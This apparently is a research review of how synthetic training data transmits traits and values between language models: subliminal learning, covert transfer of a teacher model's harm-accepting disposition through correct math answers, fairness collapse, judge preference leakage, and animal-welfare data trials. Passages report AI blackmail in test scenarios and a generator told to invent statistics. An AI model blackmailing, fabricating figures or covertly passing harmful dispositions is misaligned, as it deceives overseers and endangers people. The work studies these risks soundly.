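Developers can filter out a generator's stated opinions, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this may not be enough. They called the effect subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

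1. A system prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. Another copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, with no mention of the trait.

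A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the special prompt. The replication used students based on Qwen2.5-7B, and for several animals they again named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. The effect was larger for politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after control training and about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher primed with Trump. A simple classifier could hardly tell the panda teacher's numbers from the control numbers (AUC 0.53, where 0.50 is chance).

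The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on the corresponding numbers. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. One-digit numbers transmitted them more strongly than three-digit numbers, though the researchers had expected the opposite because one-digit numbers leave less room for a signal.

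Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A model represents each input as a long list of numbers, its activations. If $h(s, x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$ under system prompt $s$, the instruction to love cats shifts them on average by

$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{cats}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

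This shift makes the model mention cats and slightly changes which digits it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can predict those digits better by learning a similar shift, which makes it mention cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed $v$ from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared.

The explanation also accounts for why the teacher and student usually need a shared base model. In a different model, the same quirks in the digits don't correspond to the same shift. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding traits. This evidence is indirect because they tested prediction and did not train OLMo on Qwen's numbers.

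They also found that a trait passed on only if adding its vector to an untrained model could bring it out. For four of the 16 animals they tested, the vector did not bring out the trait and the trait did not pass on. By analogy, a generator may be more likely to transmit its dominant values this way than a value it represents poorly, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model often becomes more likely to express traits similar to the one its generator passes on. The pattern of related traits was fairly consistent across five models, with median correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 depending on the category. A filter or test for a single trait could therefore miss part of what a student picks up.

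*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry less. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small matrices added to a model's weights instead of changing all the weights. Subliminal learning was strongest when these matrices were of moderate size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA.

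The effect also depended on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in 13% with no system prompt, compared with about 9% for the untrained model. Number sequences seem to be an unreliable way to pass on values. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4.1 after training it with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

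### Correct answers can carry a disposition

Synthetic data used in practice are mostly text, and text seems to carry traits between unrelated models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied one such trait, a model's readiness to accept a risk to people in order to reach a business goal. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept such risks and another to avoid them. In test scenarios, the first copy chose the safe option 25% of the time and the second 56%.

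Both copies then answered science, mathematics and engineering questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained smaller student models on the answers. None of this material involved harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often the students avoided harm after this training.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points | Gap without divergence tokens |
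|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The teachers differed by 31 points, so most of the difference reached the students, including IBM's Granite, which has a different base model. Divergence tokens are the places where the two teachers would have picked different next words given the same preceding text. They made up only about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Ignoring them during training shrank the gap, while ignoring the same number of random tokens did not.

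This need not contradict the finding that number sequences pass on traits only between copies of one model. Blank and colleagues point out that some of a vector's effects can be specific to a model while others are not. Digits may carry only the model-specific effects, whereas a worked solution in English may also carry the others, because a cautious writer and a reckless one might choose different words in many places. Tang and Yen didn't test this explanation.

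The study's two teachers were built to be opposites, and ordinary generators may differ less. Teachers based on Mistral passed on much less, and a Granite student showed almost no difference between the two teachers. The students' willingness to comply with harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's. Still, if the effect occurs with ordinary generators, mathematics data could also shape a model's values, and an audit of only the examples about values would miss that influence.

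### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Developers can train a model on synthetic text, train the next model on text the first one writes, and so on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models can deteriorate irreversibly in such a loop, and called this deterioration model collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes it as a shift in which the model progressively loses low-probability events.

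Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose 200 answers express family duty and two of them are about consulting grandparents before a wedding. Even a generator that writes about this topic with exactly the right probability, 1%, has a $0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$ chance of leaving it out of 200 new answers. A model that trains only on the new answers can't bring the topic back.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. The two human answers about weddings would then stay in the dataset. That addresses accidental loss, but many generators are also systematically biased. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) shows in theory that repeated training on synthetic data adds both variance and bias.

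In an invented example of a tilt, 10% of human answers express a rare value, and each generator produces that value at half the rate found in its training data. Every round adds as many synthetic answers as there were human ones. The table gives the rare value's share of the training data under three policies.

| Round | Train on the newest synthetic answers only | Keep everything | Half human, half newest synthetic |
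|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 2.4% | 6.7% |

If everything stays in the dataset, the human answers are all still there after 20 rounds, but they are only one twenty-first of the total. The share $s_t$ follows

$$s_{t+1} = s_t\,\frac{t+1.5}{t+2}$$

and slowly approaches zero. With a fixed half of human data it settles at 6.7%, a third below where it started. In both cases, most answers could remain as good as ever, so a measure of average quality might show no problem. Keeping real data therefore protects a rare value from vanishing quickly, but doesn't preserve its share unless the developer also corrects the tilt or limits the synthetic portion.

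Li, Chen and colleagues similarly criticize the debate about collapse for largely overlooking social bias. In their experiments, the gap between men and women widened even though at least half of the data was human. Over repeated rounds, disparities in hiring grew, and results eventually got worse for the majority groups too.

### Fairness collapse

Proskurina and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then continued training over repeated rounds in one of three ways. In the human-only regime, the model kept training on the same biographies. In iterative regeneration, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies each round, and the next model trained on them starting from the same early checkpoint. In recursive contamination, each model continued from the last one, so changes to the weights also accumulated.

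The generator either completed the first 30 tokens of a human biography ("seeded") or wrote a new one after seeing three human examples ("few-shot"). To measure bias, the researchers had the model read human biographies and choose between the right profession and a similar one. If $d_c$ is the difference between men's and women's accuracy in profession $c$, the overall gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} d_c^2}$$

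Before the regimes diverged, the gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing would score 25%.

| Regime | Gap after one more round | Gap at the end | MMLU at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Iterative, seeded | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Iterative, few-shot | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Recursive, seeded | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
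| Recursive, few-shot | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |

(The human-only run had four further rounds and the others had five.)

The human-only run is evidence that synthetic text widened the gap, since more training on human text did not. But much of the increase came in the first round, and in the iterative seeded run the gap hardly grew after that. In the recursive few-shot run, the gap ended near where it began, probably because the model had deteriorated so far. Its MMLU score was at the level of guessing, and a model that guesses more treats men and women more alike.

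Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness worsens before general ability does, and call this fairness collapse. In the first round, the gap rose by 3 to 4 points while MMLU fell by less than 2, which supports their conclusion. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, improved over the rounds, but this is weak evidence of a healthy model because they measured it on each round's own training data, and synthetic text is often easy to predict.

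Results for single professions are unstable. The model recognized male attorneys as attorneys, rather than paralegals, more often than it did female attorneys. This gap rose from 21 to 49 points in the recursive seeded run but shrank to 12 points in the iterative seeded run.

The seeded runs also test whether human examples keep the gap from growing. With 30 tokens of human text at the start, only about 52% of the average biography was synthetic, and the gap still rose. But the seeds were skewed too, because the dataset was balanced by profession but not by gender. About 91% of the nurses in the test set are women. Seeds with equal numbers of men and women might have worked better. Human examples of a sparse value could likewise pass on a skew as well as correct one.

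### Attempts to reduce inheritance

Li, Chen and colleagues tried three remedies in training: a token that warns of possible bias, masks over words that identify groups, and a loss term that pulls generated text toward the distribution of real text. How well each worked depended on the task and the kind of bias, and none was a general solution.

Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference between the student models in Tang and Yen's study, and could add a shift that depended on the rewriter. Preference optimization after the transfer made the students more careful about harm, but the harm-accepting teacher's student remained less careful than the unmodified teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples lowered harm avoidance. Filtering the text may not help either, because students still moved toward the teacher's disposition when they wrote their own answers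 and the teacher only scored them.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of animal preferences in eight new fine-tuning tasks and presents STIFLE, a method that can detect and prevent this transfer without harming task performance. The experiments used only one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with LoRA, so they don't show whether STIFLE would stop a disposition from transferring between model families.

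There is little evidence that using several generators dilutes the quirks of each. In the training tests on PRISM, answers from 21 models helped much less with traditional values than answers from one model instructed to be diverse. Combining models that share a lean will also reinforce it.

Selecting among the outputs looks more promising. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) found that student models passively inherit properties of their generator, and then selected outputs from one or several models for desired properties. This lowered toxicity by up to 40% and raised lexical diversity by up to 43%. Both are easy to measure automatically, but selecting for family duty would require a classifier that recognizes it in all its forms.

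Developers can also direct a generator toward whatever the data lack. *Gap Detection* (2026) compared this approach with accumulating generated text over five rounds. Directed generation had a higher Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct texts, by 1.4 with GPT-4o-mini, 3.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison did not include repeated runs, so some of the difference between generators could be noise. A set with more distinct texts also may not represent the people who hold a value more faithfully.

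### Judges related to the generator

Testing the finished model may not catch inherited distortions, because another language model often does the grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that a judge model tends to give higher scores to models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three generators then judged the students against each other on two general benchmarks. If a student wins a share $a$ of its comparisons when its own generator is the judge, and $b$ when the rival's generator is the judge, the bias is

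$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

and the preference leakage score averages this over the two students. If each student won 62% of the time with its own generator as judge and 38% with the other, the score would be 24%.

| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

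The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama does not rule out leakage. The score compares two judges, so it is also zero if both have the same preferences. If every available model favored the same narrow version of family duty, the score would show no leakage.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the generators, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when they were more distant ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score grew with the share of synthetic data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was only 5.2% when the generators chose between existing answers for DPO instead of writing new ones for SFT. This is some reason to let a model label human answers where enough exist, though the score could also have been lower because DPO changed the students less.

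When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, so recognition apparently doesn't explain why they favored these students. A small classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Style explains part of the bias. In a separate test with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model removed stylistic features from the answers.

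Li, Sun and colleagues measured general quality, not values, but they found more leakage on subjective questions such as writing than on mathematics. Judging whether an answer expresses family duty well is very subjective. If a generator always presents the duty as a lifestyle choice, and then grades a student that has learned to do the same, it may well count the student's answers as good examples of the value.

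On pairs that people had already judged, the researchers measured how much more often GPT-4, acting as a judge, wrongly preferred a related model's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a prompt warning the judge about the bias. It was 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, and having the judge reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6. The best method lowered it to 7.3 by using a held-out set to estimate the judge's bias and adjust its scores. For an underrepresented value, a developer would want such a set to include judgments from people who hold the value.

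## Trials of synthetic data for a sparse value

Concern for animals is a convenient value for testing synthetic data because ordinary alignment data contain so little of it that researchers can attribute most of any change to the examples they add. In the main trial, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on generated documents scored 77% on a test of concern for animals, while a model trained on generated questions and answers scored 40%. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the two scored about the same. A follow-up study found that how much of the value remains depends heavily on the later training.

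### Documents from a template

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to generate about 3,000 documents. They filled in a template for each request with random choices from lists of 50 institutions, 40 fields, eight types of document, seven styles of reasoning and a few other features. One request might produce a policy memo on urban planning that argues from economic efficiency.

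The template also included a core claim, credited to research at Berkeley, that an AI trained as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant comes to care about non-human beings without being taught to. The template ended with the instruction "Make it authoritative with realistic statistics." In response, Gemini invented findings, such as a 65% drop in the displacement of urban foxes in Singapore.

The lists allow about 2.7 million combinations, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" across the fields, hoping the model would learn to think about suffering in all of them. The average similarity in meaning between two documents was 0.48, where 1 is identical.

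For comparison, the researchers built a set of questions and answers with an average similarity of 0.21. One model wrote a user's question about a randomly chosen animal, and another wrote a compassionate answer. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs.

### What the scores measure

The test, ANIMA (Animal Norms in Moral Assessment), has 26 questions about situations that affect animals' welfare, though the user may not mention it. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park. In another, a farmer has a week to plan how to spray 1,200 acres of corn. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grades each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 dimensions apply. Three apply to the corn question: noticing the harm to animals, offering low-cost ways to reduce it, and making practical suggestions.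 An answer that warned about poisoned wildlife but suggested nothing would get one point out of three.

| Training data about animals | Before further training | After 2,500 unrelated examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The question-and-answer model gained 11 points from examples unrelated to animals, so ANIMA seems to measure skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals. The base version of Llama, which has no assistant training, also rose from 10% to 20% after 5,000 examples from Alpaca.

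The last column shows that the documents no longer did better than questions and answers, but some of their effect evidently lasted. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained another copy of Llama on documents about urban density, generated in the same way. After 5,000 unrelated examples, this model scored 44.8% and one trained on animal documents scored 55.7%. The questions and answers may have had a lasting effect of about the same size.

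The paper lists gains that survive ordinary fine-tuning among its contributions but also reports that the documents' advantage disappears. These can both be true because they involve different comparisons. The paper's conclusion that documents were more robust than questions and answers is harder to defend, since the document model lost 25 points and the question-and-answer model lost none.

### Problems with the comparison

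The document model trained on 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, about 27 times as many as the question-and-answer model's 0.19 million. The documents were long, and the document model learned from all of their text. The question-and-answer model learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of format and quantity. A fairer test would use only about 90 documents, or 27 times as many questions and answers.

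Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the results, which risks the preference leakage that Li, Sun and colleagues measured. Nobody had checked its grades against human experts' grades. The 36-point gap is probably too large for leakage alone to explain, but regrading the results with another company's model could show how much leakage contributed.

The number of questions also limits precision. Brazilek and Tidmarsh asked each question 30 times and put the standard error at about 0.3 points, but repeating the same questions doesn't measure how much the score would change with different ones. In the follow-up study, which compared models across 30 questions, the 95% intervals extended 8 to 10 points either way. By that measure, the 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gap after 2,500 unrelated examples could be.

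The urban density documents are a useful control for format, but they don't show whether an effect comes from the topic of animals or the stance the documents take on it. OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI had similar effects on most of its chat tests. ANIMA gives points for raising an animal's interests, so even documents that dismissed animal welfare might increase the score by making the model more likely to mention the subject. Training a third model on such documents would test this.

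### The choice of generator

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also gave the same template to three generators and trained a separate copy of Llama on 1,000 documents from each. The copy trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7% on ANIMA, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini did best because its developers optimized it to follow a broad range of instructions, whereas Grok's developers focused on reasoning and Anthropic optimized Haiku for speed.

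Preference leakage would produce the same ranking, because the judge was the same Gemini model. The researchers trained only one model per generator, and the gaps of 8 and 9 points are about as large as the margin of error in the follow-up. They had also used Gemini for their other documents, so the template may have suited Gemini better than the other two generators. The experiment is therefore only a weak reason to prefer Gemini, though it is a good reason to try several generators.

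### Compassion that pays for itself

The documents consistently present concern for animals as good management. In them, institutions that consider welfare get better crop yields, more innovation and more accurate AI systems. Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose this approach over moral instructions because they wanted the model to treat welfare as part of competent work. They acknowledge that compassion and efficiency must conflict once an organization has made all the improvements that serve both.

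A model could learn from these documents that considering animals leads to good results, which is a different value from caring about animals. The two values lead to different advice when kindness costs money, such as when a farmer asks whether to buy larger cages that won't increase output.

ANIMA is poorly suited to detecting this difference. Its harm-reduction dimension covers only alternatives that require little extra sacrifice. The document model did slightly worse than the question-and-answer model on that dimension, on explaining trade-offs, and on raising large harms that the user hadn't mentioned. It did better on considering future effects, giving more weight to greater harms, and admitting uncertainty. To find out which value the model learned, researchers could generate a second set of documents in which institutions make real sacrifices to protect animals, then test both models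 on choices that require such sacrifices.

### Effects on the treatment of people

The animal documents also seemed to make the model kinder to people, although the researchers wrote them to cover only animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the animal model with the urban density model on questions such as how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. The animal model scored significantly higher before and after a short period of ordinary SFT.

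This is encouraging if the worry is that one value will crowd out another, but the test was rough. It was short, and it mixed questions about compassion with questions about power-seeking and about trading one ability for another. Both models had so little training as assistants that they often went off topic or wrote gibberish.

The animal model was also more reluctant to accept changes to its values and seemed to defer less to users. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that this could be good or bad, depending on which values a model already has. But the documents barely changed the score on a standard benchmark of corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction (0.365 without them and 0.367 with them). Power-seeking and resistance to jailbreaks did not change significantly either.

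### What later training removes

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) gave different further training to copies of a Llama model already trained on 3,000 documents about animals. For SFT, they used 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers, or Magicoder, a set of programming exercises. For reinforcement learning, they used 1,500 prompts from Magicoder or from another general collection. The scores come from 30 English questions in a later version of ANIMA.

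| Further training | ANIMA score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on general helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general helpfulness | 15.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |

The loss after SFT on helpfulness is far larger than the margin of error, but the gain after SFT on coding is within it, with a 95% interval from a 5-point loss to a 15-point gain. The same pattern appeared on 84 questions in other languages, although all the further training was in English. The score on those questions was 38.6% before the further training, 22.9% after SFT on helpfulness, and 48.6% after SFT on coding.

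Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training changes the same internal representations that carry moral judgments, while coding mostly uses others. They didn't examine the models' internals, and there are simpler explanations. Dolly has known quality problems, including truncated instructions and poorly written answers. About 10% of a small sample of outputs from the Dolly-trained model were garbled. When a rancher asked about wild horses, that model gave a few sentences on culling and fencing and scored 0%. The coding model listed culling, fertility control and relocation, with the drawbacks of each, and scored 100%. Scoring answers by the number of considerations they include tends to favor longer, better organized ones.

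General damage would also explain the results on the control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend concern to things that can't plausibly feel anything. A model that had lost only its compassion should still pass them, but the score fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training and rose to 78% after coding. These percentages match five, two and seven passes out of nine, so they may come from three questions asked three times each.

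The study also has no model that went through the same further training without the animal documents, so the 35.7% might still include a gain from them.

A second test covers broader moral questions, such as how to treat a grandmother with dementia. On its 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points. In a run that added Hindi and Malay, the two models had nearly the same overall score. Seawell and colleagues mainly attribute this to the coding model's weak answers in Hindi, but its lead in English was also only 2.8 points in that run. If it had kept its 25.5-point lead in English, it would have finished about 6 points ahead overall. Until someone explains why the two English results differ, the claim that helpfulness training harms moral reasoning in general is doubtful.

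Reinforcement learning lowered ANIMA scores in both arms, even with coding prompts, so training on coding can also weaken the value. But in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's earlier paper, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) greatly reduced compassion and reinforcement learning did not. Both studies used the same general reward model for helpfulness, so neither the training method nor the reward model alone predicts the loss of compassion.

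Training an assistant only on code doesn't avoid the problem. Including animal welfare in the helpfulness examples or training on code first might preserve the value, but Seawell and colleagues tested neither. They recommend testing the assistant's concern for animals after further training, because standard measures of helpfulness and safety don't detect the loss.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

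Some of the animal documents' effect came from their claims about AI. Brazilek and Tidmarsh generated 5,400 documents that described AI assistants as compassionate and another 5,400 that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The documents about AI assistants led to higher ANIMA scores, perhaps because they taught the model how an assistant is supposed to behave.

Tice and colleagues used the same idea when they added stories of well-behaved AI to pretraining, and their effect lasted much better. It survived SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. They used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, roughly a thousand times as much as the animal trial.

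The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the difference. In one version, Tice and colleagues added only 500 million tokens at the end of pretraining, then trained on about 4 billion tokens of SFT data, and most of the benefit remained. In the animal trial, the documents almost certainly contained more text than the 5,000 short examples that followed.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from scratch. But their experiment on AI assistants began with a base model, and they still saw a large drop after SFT.

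The difference between the tests may matter more. Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between two written actions, whereas ANIMA often requires a model to bring up animals unprompted. A model might still recognize the better option even if it has stopped raising the subject itself.

The documents in the AI trial were also much closer to the test. For each of 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and behaved well. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook. Misaligned choices on these still fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorized particular scenarios. But these questions had the same two-choice format as the others and covered related risks.

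Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices on the main questions from 45% to 9% by adding documents with good examples, but only to 31% by filtering out most discussion of AI. With the added documents, average scores on seven general benchmarks were modestly lower, by 2 to 4 points, after all training. The researchers trained each version once, so part of that drop could be chance.

### Teaching reasons, and how far they carry

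Kutasov and colleagues had more success with synthetic data, which they generated more carefully. To create examples of advice on ethical dilemmas, Claude drafted a user's request, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Models trained on this data misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios. The rate rose to 19% without the final rewrite, but only to 2% without the revision of the request. For a value like family duty, this suggests putting most of the effort into the answers, though the rewrite can only add what the written standard contains.

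They also generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI characters. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in test scenarios from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and didn't resemble the test. For the documents, they instructed Claude not to invent facts about the world and to vary the tone, including some criticism of the constitution. The animal template did nearly the opposite, with invented statistics and uniform praise.

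The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues used training environments that rewarded harmlessness, so their later training supported what the documents had taught. In the animal trials, no later stage rewarded concern for animals. This seems a plausible reason for the difference in durability, and it implies that a sparse value will need some support at every stage. One could test this by adding a few hundred examples about animals to the Dolly data and repeating Seawell and colleagues' experiment.

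Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later Anthropic post about research plans. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is a general judgment, so it doesn't refute particular experiments.

Kutasov and colleagues found examples of both outcomes. Training directly on scenarios like the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training, Sonnet still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Training on advice to users carried over better, though mostly to other tests of whether an AI breaks rules or harms people to achieve a goal. These results don't establish that generated answers about living near a parent would teach a model to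 respect a family's wishes about a wedding.

### Eighty answers written by a person

Before models could write good training examples, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* that a small amount of human writing could change a model's behavior. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position they wanted the model to take on each. They then fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions and answers. A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long.

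Seventy of the questions were broad, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten covered topics that an early version had handled badly. According to the answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

Three people rated each output from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher on every topic, and the improvement grew with model size. On most tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's.

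Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would help. The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the original and fine-tuned models. But only the fine-tuned models' training examples shared the test's question-and-answer format. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to write a thoughtful answer, much as unrelated training raised scores on ANIMA.

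The result still makes a small set of human-written answers a strong alternative to synthetic data. People who hold a value could write 80 answers themselves, and their examples wouldn't contain a generator's distortions. Modern assistants have had far more training than GPT-3, so 80 answers might change them less. A useful trial would train copies of the same current model on 80 human answers, 80 generated ones and several thousand generated ones, and compare them with a copy that gets no extra training but has the value described in its system prompt. Neither animal study included human-written examples or a prompt asking the model to consider animals.

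### Religious and cultural values

Solaiman and Dennison examined religion only through the words their models associated with different groups. The largest original model's top word for Muslims was "Brotherhood", which refers to an Islamist movement. After fine-tuning it was "Heterosexual", and some smaller fine-tuned models still produced words about terrorism. For Jews, "Intelligence", another stereotype, replaced derogatory words. These tests measure how a model describes religious people, and a model could do well on them but still be unable to give advice that a religious person would recognize as their own.

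Zhang, Milli and colleagues came closer to a trial with a cultural value in their training tests on PRISM, where synthetic answers taught a small Llama model to express traditional values. But GPT-4o was the only judge, so the tests show that the model's answers moved toward what GPT-4o counts as traditional.

Human judges could settle the matter only if they held the value in question. Raters in PALMS judged how well answers fit a set of positions. Solaiman and Dennison say those positions came from a US lens, and they warn that choosing one position for a large group can marginalize minorities within it. A trial of family duty would therefore need judges from several of the communities that hold the value, including people who disagree about what a grown child owes a parent.
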